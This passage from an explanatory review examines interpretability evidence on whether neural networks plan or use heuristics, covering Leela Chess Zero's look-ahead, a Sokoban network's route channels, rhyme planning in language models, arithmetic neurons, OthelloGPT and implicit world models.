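Better heuristics can let a player search deeper. A player who considers six moves at every turn must examine 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences to look three moves ahead. If experience narrows this to three moves worth considering, looking five moves ahead takes 3⁵ = 243 sequences, only slightly more.

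Whether practice replaces search probably depends on how much the task varies. The rat's levers always do the same thing, so a stored response is enough until the experimenter makes the food unpleasant. A board game keeps producing new positions, so a player benefits from using the time that heuristics save to look further ahead. The same should hold for networks if Hubinger and colleagues' argument about varied tasks is right.

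### A network that learns when to think

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) compared people with a neural network on the same planning task. The 94 human participants had to find a hidden reward in a small maze and then return to it from random starting points as often as possible in 20 seconds. They paused for longer when they were far from the reward and before their first move from a new starting point.

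The network could either move or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, using its own predictions of where each would lead. A move took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds and an imagined sequence took 120, so imagining three sequences took slightly less time than one wasted move. The result of each imagined sequence went back into the network as input. If the sequence reached the reward, the network became more likely to take that path, and otherwise it became less likely to.

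The researchers did not specify when the network should use this ability. After training on 8 million of 270 million possible mazes, it generated an imagined sequence on about 30% of its steps. It tended to do so in situations where people paused for longer. This was partly because imagined sequences were more frequent and pauses were longer when the reward was far away, but a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for distance.

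When the network simulates several paths and uses the results to pick one, it is searching. The researchers built in the ability to simulate sequences, and the network learned during training when it was worth using, so the experiment does not show that training alone would have produced search. A network that developed look-ahead without such help is stronger evidence for that.

The model is useful mainly because it connects behaviour to measurable brain activity. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally respond to particular places sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze and found that the replays closely resembled the network's imagined sequences. If replay serves the same purpose as these imagined sequences, it should happen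 most when planning is useful, and it should change where the animal goes next. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports the first prediction in people, reporting more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more beneficial. A stronger test of the second prediction would be to interrupt replay and see whether animals choose worse routes in situations where the network relies on imagined sequences.

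### Using the same tests on neural networks

Artificial networks can also pass these tests without planning. Wang and colleagues, whose recurrent networks learned to play slot machines, also trained one on the two-step task. A model-free algorithm set the network's parameters, but once these were frozen, its choices showed the model-based pattern. The network may have learned to predict where each option would lead. Akam and colleagues' simulations suggest that it could instead have tracked which room was good and had a fixed response for each. Reversing the links between options and rooms would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that training had not included such reversals. If it had, the network might have learned fixed responses for the reversed links too.

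To test devaluation in a neural network, researchers can freeze its parameters and then tell it, or show it in a separate setting, that a reward has become worthless. The network's first choice after the change is the most informative, because it can still learn in context with frozen parameters. Later choices may only reflect what it has learned from the reward's absence during the test, just as a rat may stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

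Networks also allow some experiments that are very difficult with animals. Researchers can run the same network twice from the same state and change a single thing. They can also intervene on its memory, roughly as Cruse and Wehner proposed doing with an ant by carrying it to a feeding site. If they suspect that part of a network represents a future position, they can replace that part's state with its state from another situation and leave everything else alone. If the network uses that information to choose, its choice should change in a way they can predict. Researchers have used such interventions on networks that play chess.

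## Networks found to look ahead

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, combines a neural network with a hand-written search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this to explore how the game might continue. Without the search, the network has to pick each move in a single run, but it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above a typical club player. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone to find out whether it relies on heuristics about the current position or works out future moves during that run.

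The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each square has its own list of 768 numbers. Researchers can therefore look for information about a future move in the lists for the squares that the move involves.

### Three methods and one chess position

In one puzzle, White can move a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Someone who considered only the first move would see White giving away a knight for nothing. The network picks the knight move, but this might be because of the rook move that follows or because the position resembles others where such a sacrifice worked.

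Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. The researchers make a small change to the board, here on h6, so that the knight move is no longer best. They run the network on both boards and record its internal numbers. Then they run it on the original board again, but in one layer they overwrite the numbers for a single square with those from the changed board. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the network's choice of that move depended on information stored at that square in that layer.

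In an early layer, the most important square is h6, where the two boards differ. In a late layer it is g6, where the knight will land, because the network calculates each move's score from its starting and landing squares. In a middle layer it is h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn. Since h4 does not directly affect the knight move's score, its importance suggests that the network is using the future rook move.

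The result would mean little if even a simple heuristic would detect the change to the board, as with a missing queen. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many small changes and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of the network.

Ablation means switching off part of a network, usually by setting it to zero, to see how the output changes. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information every square takes from every other. Researchers can zero the one weight that lets g6 take information from h4. If the knight move depends on the rook move, the probability of the knight move should then fall.

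Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the future move from the network's internal state. Given g6, the landing square of the first move, the probe has to predict where White's next move will start (d4) and land (h4). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself, so as a check the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

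### Results from 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept the about 22,500 that Leela could solve but the weaker network could not. They count each side's move as one move, so the rook move in the example is the third.

They measured each effect by the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. They also patched the most important of the 61 squares left in each puzzle after excluding the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

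The ablation targeted a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position.

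They also found heads whose attention follows the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These seem to help the network determine what a piece could do after a future move. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for that move's piece from carrying information out of the square where it landed. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

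The probe named the third move's landing square correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the probe on the random network.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, since patching and ablation show that the network uses the information and the probe shows what the information is. They do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers picked puzzles that were likely to require it. In 83% of these puzzles, the first move puts a piece on a square where the opponent's reply also lands, usually to capture it. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others, so their study does not show that the network searches.

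### Longer lines and a second option

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Probes found some information about the fifth and seventh moves, though for the seventh it was only weakly present, but still more than in a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves when they followed a familiar pattern, such as a capture on one square followed by a move to another. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate rule for each. But the mechanism is quite specialised, since the head mattered most when checkmate was near and a different head was more active in other positions.

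To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it gave about half the probability to each of two good first moves. Patching the landing square of one of these moves made the network more likely to choose the other. This is unsurprising, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so weakening one favourite strengthens the other. Patching the landing square of the third move in one of the lines was more informative, because that square mattered only later in the line. This often made the network favour the first move of the other line.

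A network that compares the consequences of two lines of play to choose between them is doing a small search. Cruz found some evidence that Leela does this, but the effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one best line. Cruz also acknowledges that the methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence from Leela is therefore strong for look-ahead but only suggestive for search.

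### Checkmates that the network finds and then drops

Leela sometimes finds a short checkmate, the least a network that looks ahead should do, and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading the network's preferred move after every layer. They used a method called the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and uses the network's normal output stage to turn the internal numbers at that point into move probabilities. The moves from each layer were good enough to enter in a tournament.

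| Moves taken from | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

In one puzzle, the top-ranked moves were greedy captures in the early layers, checks in layer 9, and a quiet rook move in layer 12. Only the final output ranked the correct knight sacrifice first. These stages look like a series of increasingly complex heuristics.

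In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This ensured that the network could follow the winning line to the end.

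About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The winning move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. A second output of the network, the value head, estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the player's chances higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. This comparison alone does not prove that the network detected the win in advance, because the value head evaluates positions after the move has been played.

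Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, the winning move had a final probability of 5.8%. Setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero reduced this to 1.0%. Look-ahead still favoured the winning move, but something else outweighed it.

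The researchers suspected a preference for safe play. To measure it, they used hand-written formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a feature on average:

Δc = Σ π(m)·Δc(m)

π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the feature. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a sacrifice that reduces it by 10. Its average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones put increasing weight on the player's own safety.

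They then steered the network by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal state at layer 13 during a run. This made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Adding random numbers of the same size helped much less.

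With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than recover forgotten answers. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them even if safe play had never displaced a correct answer. The 71.7% figure supports the explanation but does not measure how many puzzles the network forgot for this reason. Sandmann and colleagues did not find out exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

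The training objective does not seem to explain the failure. The network was trained to match how often the hand-written search visited each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so matching the search would have meant playing that move. Positions like these are probably very rare in training games, and in most positions the last layers make the network much stronger. A preference for safe moves is a good example of a heuristic, because it works well in ordinary games but fails when a sacrifice wins.

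This heuristic competes with the look-ahead mechanism to determine the move, and researchers can weaken either one separately. Cutting the attention link that carries future moves makes the winning move less likely, while steering against safety makes it more likely. The network seems to use both planning and heuristics about the current position, because it can drop a checkmate it has found, yet the landing squares of future moves still strongly affect its choice. Finding a planning mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

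### Planning routes in Sokoban

Sokoban gives a clearer view of how a network could build and compare plans. In this puzzle game, a player must push four boxes onto four targets on a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless early move can leave one permanently stuck in a corner and make the level impossible to solve.

Researchers have studied a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced for this game in 2019. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying its internal state forward. Each layer stores 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square on the board. The layers update these grids with kernels, small tables of weights applied in the same way at every square. The network learned to play by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

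The network solves more levels if it gets extra passes before its first move. This looks like planning, but heuristics might also benefit from extra computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions.

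Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the short one was blocked. When the player had to stand still for five turns, the plans read by the probes matched its later moves more and more closely.

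To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added numbers from the probes to its internal state to mark the squares on the short route as unused and to point the player or box towards the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with numbers from random probes.

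| Layer | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random interventions sometimes worked too, so the gap between the columns matters more than the success rate. The gap is large for the player's route in every layer and for the box's route in the third. Bush and colleagues also found that, during training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the time it had developed good representations of these plans. They found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers as well, so recurrence may not be necessary.

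### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read plans in a network of the same design without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold parts of future routes. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

Suppose a box is in the first square of a corridor and its target is in the fifth, so the player has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first activates "box right" on square 1, where the box starts, and on square 4, next to the target. One kernel copies the activation forwards from 1 to 2, and another copies it backwards from 4 to 3. The two pieces meet to form a complete route. Other kernels can continue a route round a corner, but their weights are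 smaller, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.

If a wall blocks square 3, it produces a negative number there, which the backward kernel carries to square 2 and then to square 1. This cancels the route and allows another to form. Programmers call this backtracking when they write it into a search algorithm.

If two routes from a box are possible, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the one with the higher activation wins. In a level the researchers built with two equally good routes, one took over within a few passes. When they removed the connections through which these channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

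To test the channels' role, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recalculate whatever it could from the current board. Doing this to the 59 route channels cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels, to make the groups equal in size, still cut the rate by 41.3%. In another test, they changed the numbers in the box and player channels to make the network take a different action, which worked 88.1% of the time. Making the kernels that extend routes 1.4 times as strong also let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

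They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The case that it searches is good, because it builds several routes, drops those that run into obstacles and selects one of the rest. The case that it represents an objective is also quite good, because targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones, and these spread along each route until they affect which one the network selects. However, the network has no separate store for its objective, which is built into the kernels that start and extend routes. Whether this is explicit enough for Hubinger and colleagues' definition is debatable, but it comes closer than anything found in Leela.

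The network's objective also differs slightly from the training objective. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers along a route do not measure its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference does little harm in ordinary levels and would be hard to notice from the network's behaviour alone.

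Each kernel is also a simple heuristic. One of them amounts to "if a box will move right from this square, it will move right from the next square too". No single kernel contains a route, but together they can produce and compare several. This network's search is therefore made of distributed heuristics, so even a complete list of them would not rule out search.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

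Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, sometimes prepares a rhyme well before the end of a line of poetry. Language models write one token at a time, so they could leave the rhyme until the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

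Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like", which leads into the comparison with a rabbit.

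Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their copy of the model may have missed some features.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, because a future word affects the words before it. The model also represents two possible endings, which could be the beginning of a search. But the experiments do not establish search, because they do not show that the model works out how the line would turn out with each ending and compares the results.

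### Finding a future word is not enough

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a strict test for planning in language models. A representation of a future word has to cause the model to produce that word and also affect the words leading up to it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this is not planning if the model would have written "is" next without that representation.

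A simple example that can pass the test is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Removing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where a model had chosen it correctly. Making those features five times as strong helped models that had chosen wrongly, including those with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The look-ahead in this example is only one word.

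The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When researchers changed its representation of the sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the second line did not prepare for that rhyme. With the last word removed, the model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the altered one. It seemed to write most of the line first and look back for the sound only near the end.

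Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for lines with two different rhymes, then added this difference to its internal state at the end of a first line. In one example, steering the model towards "-ight" changed an ending about joy that "will sing" to one about "a golden light". To check whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

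The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The words "bathed in golden" make "light" likely even if the model produced the start of the line without planning. In one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affected words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features in larger models that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". Both results could come from models that plan the last few words of a line but not the whole line.

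### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can be misleading. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied its internal state from the second run into the first. If the copied state held the rhyme that the model used, the next line should rhyme with "fear".

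The table gives how often this worked when they copied the state from every layer at one place in the text.

| Model | Copied at the last word of the line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, it moved this information from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. Copying what those heads carried changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for copying the whole state at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but no other model came close.

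The high figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning. Changing how a model represents "fright" is rather like changing the word in the prompt, so it would affect the rhyme even if the model didn't start choosing one until the end of the next line. The evidence for look-ahead is stronger in Gemma-3-27B, because it stores the rhyme at the line break, and Maar and colleagues found that steering the model there also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. None of these studies shows a language model comparing the results of several complete lines, so none establishes search within a single run.

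Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual first stage of training gives models little reason to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an accountant", it is still given "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake doesn't make that word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning should help more. Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions scored higher on their planning measures than versions without that training, and both studies found more planning in larger models. Today's leading models are larger and have had much more reinforcement learning, so they may plan further ahead within a single run than any of the language models in these experiments.

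## Networks found to rely on many local rules

Leela can favour a safe move over a checkmate that its look-ahead has found. Researchers have found little besides heuristics in some other networks, and they argue that these heuristics account for nearly everything those networks do.

To explain a network's behaviour as the result of many local rules, researchers have to identify the rules, show that together they produce the behaviour, and predict where they will fail. If nobody has identified the rules, "heuristics" is only a name for whatever the network is doing. The rules researchers find may contribute very little to the behaviour. A good set of heuristics and an exact method give the same answers most of the time, so the errors are often the best way to tell them apart. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a similar cycle for studying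 any network, in which researchers split it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour.

### Adding 47 and 85 by voting

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer problems such as 226 − 68. These models represent each number as a single token (up to 1,000 in the Llama 3 models), so unlike a child doing column addition, they do not receive the digits separately.

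Activation patching showed which parts of the models matter. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last token, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Each neuron works much like a perceptron, except that its output can vary in strength. The more strongly it responds to a problem, the more it raises the scores of certain answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

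Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when it has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules like these, although a match required only 60% of the problems that most activated a neuron to fit the rule.

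Suppose a network adds 47 and 85 using three such rules, each of which gives one vote to every answer it allows. These rules are invented, but they are of the types found in the models.

- One number is in the forties and the other in the eighties, so the answer is between 120 and 140.
- One number ends in 7 and the other in 5, so the answer ends in 2.
- The numbers leave remainders of 2 and 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is a multiple of 3.

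| Possible answer | Between 120 and 140 | Ends in 2 | Multiple of 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 131 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| **132** | Yes | Yes | Yes | **3** |
| 142 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 162 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

No single rule can compute the sum, but together the rules give 132 the highest score. Without the last rule, 122 and 132 would tie, so the network would still sometimes be right.

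Similarly, when the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type in Llama3-8B, accuracy on problems where that type of rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It generally fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 such neurons in each layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. This was true throughout the part of training the researchers examined, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

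The study therefore identifies many of the rules and gives good evidence that they produce the answers, but it explains the model's errors less well. On average, more of the neurons applied to problems the model got wrong, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it failed when too few rules applied. In those problems, the correct answer received a slightly lower total score from the rules. This fits the rule-based explanation but is not enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

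### The same sum on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more regular method in almost the same models. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and in a slightly later version of Llama3-8B.

These models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so 7, 47 and 87 are at the same point on it. Other circles repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers. The line and circles together form a kind of helix.

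Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle of 10, each unit is 36°, so 47 is at 7 × 36 = 252° and 85 is at 5 × 36 = 180°. The total is 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2. On the circle of 100, each unit is 3.6°. The angles are 169.2° and 306°, which add up to a full turn plus 115.2°, the position of 32. The answer must therefore end in 32, and the line shows that it is 132 and not 32. A network could combine the angles using the identity

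cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal state for that number. Inserting the original number's true state raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the matching point on their helix raised it by 7.21, so the helix contains most of the information the model uses. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms or slightly fewer raised it by only 3.09.

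They found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build the helix for the answer and that later layers read it, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They wrote that this method might be one of several in the same model. The evidence for it was weaker in the Llama model.

The two explanations are more compatible than they look. A neuron that responds to the position of 2 on the circle of 10 will look like a rule for answers ending in 2. A neuron that responds to part of the circle of 100 might look like a rule for answers between 150 and 180. Testing larger numbers could distinguish the two, because a neuron that responds only to position on this circle should respond again between 250 and 280, while one that follows a range rule should not. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of a wider collection of rules, so the disagreement is mostly about whether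 the neurons follow a single scheme.

### Does an Othello network know the board?

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves in random games. It never receives the board, but its top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

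Probes can read from OthelloGPT's internal state whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The network also uses this information. When Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the network's internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, with almost no exceptions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

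*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on LessWrong, examined how the network computes the state of the board. One of the network's rules is roughly "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule can be wrong because it does not check who owned B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

To predict legal moves, the network uses neurons that detect particular arrangements of discs. Neurons in three of the layers, alone or in small groups, detected about 75% of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can legally play in a corner during the first few moves.

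The report identifies some of the rules very clearly, but it gives less evidence that they produce the network's behaviour. Switching off an arrangement neuron in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15 points, so the neurons there normally lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggested that the network might make its rare illegal moves in unusual positions that its rules handle badly, but they had not yet checked this.

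The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board is consistent with this account, since a network could use local rules to work out the whole board. A person would update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. As one commenter on the report explained, it also cannot reuse its finished board from the previous move, because that board appears only in a late layer, where the early layers cannot access it. Making rough estimates and correcting them in later layers may be close to the best method available to a network with this design.

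Some Othello networks may track only part of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a network that predicted moves and trained it further to output the board. The network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves.

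### A taxi network with a strange map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that gives good directions contains a map. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on random wandering that ended at the destination.

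All the networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of tests. The researchers then checked whether the networks treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same intersection and have the same destination, any route open to one is open to the other. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-route network scored 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1.

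A map drawn from the random-route network's directions contained streets that had impossible orientations and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the same rate, was much more accurate, so occasional mistakes did not seem to explain the result.

When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to detour from its chosen route on 1% of turns, the share of valid routes dropped from 99% to less than 70%. A 40-turn route would have about a 33% chance of including at least one detour, so a single detour may often have been enough to make the network fail. With detours on 10% of turns, fewer than 10% of routes were valid. The random-route network was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the researchers forced it to take the worst legal turn 75% of the time.

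The paper found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random games and random routes include many situations that experts would avoid, so a network trained on them gets less use from rules that cover only the usual situations.

### The map was there after all

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route network. They could read the taxi's current intersection correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the network's internal state to move the taxi to another intersection, it chose the right turn for the new place in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The network also represents the direction of the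 destination. Without this representation, it still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

The network's problem was losing track of the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections with a much smaller set of numbers, so their representations overlap. The signal for the true intersection weakens when a taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. A different intersection can then become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true location. These conditions occurred in 0.1% of situations in training and 5.4% in the tests. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so many cases of mistaking one intersection for another are harmless.

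Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by continually strengthening the signal for the true intersection. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the weak signal explains some of the failures there but not all.

This shows that inferring a collection of heuristics from errors alone is risky, because a bad map and a good map with an unreliable "you are here" marker can produce the same wrong turns. But Beckmann and colleagues did not find a hidden map in the networks trained on shortest routes. In the smaller network, they could reliably read the current intersection for only 12.7% of intersections, and the network never succeeded on their detour test. It did have a working compass, so its good directions may come from that compass and rules for familiar routes, much as insects can get home using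 separate memories of places. Nobody has identified those rules yet, so this explanation is likely but not established.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns a general law like Newton's. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

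The researchers then trained the network on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet so that it could predict the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

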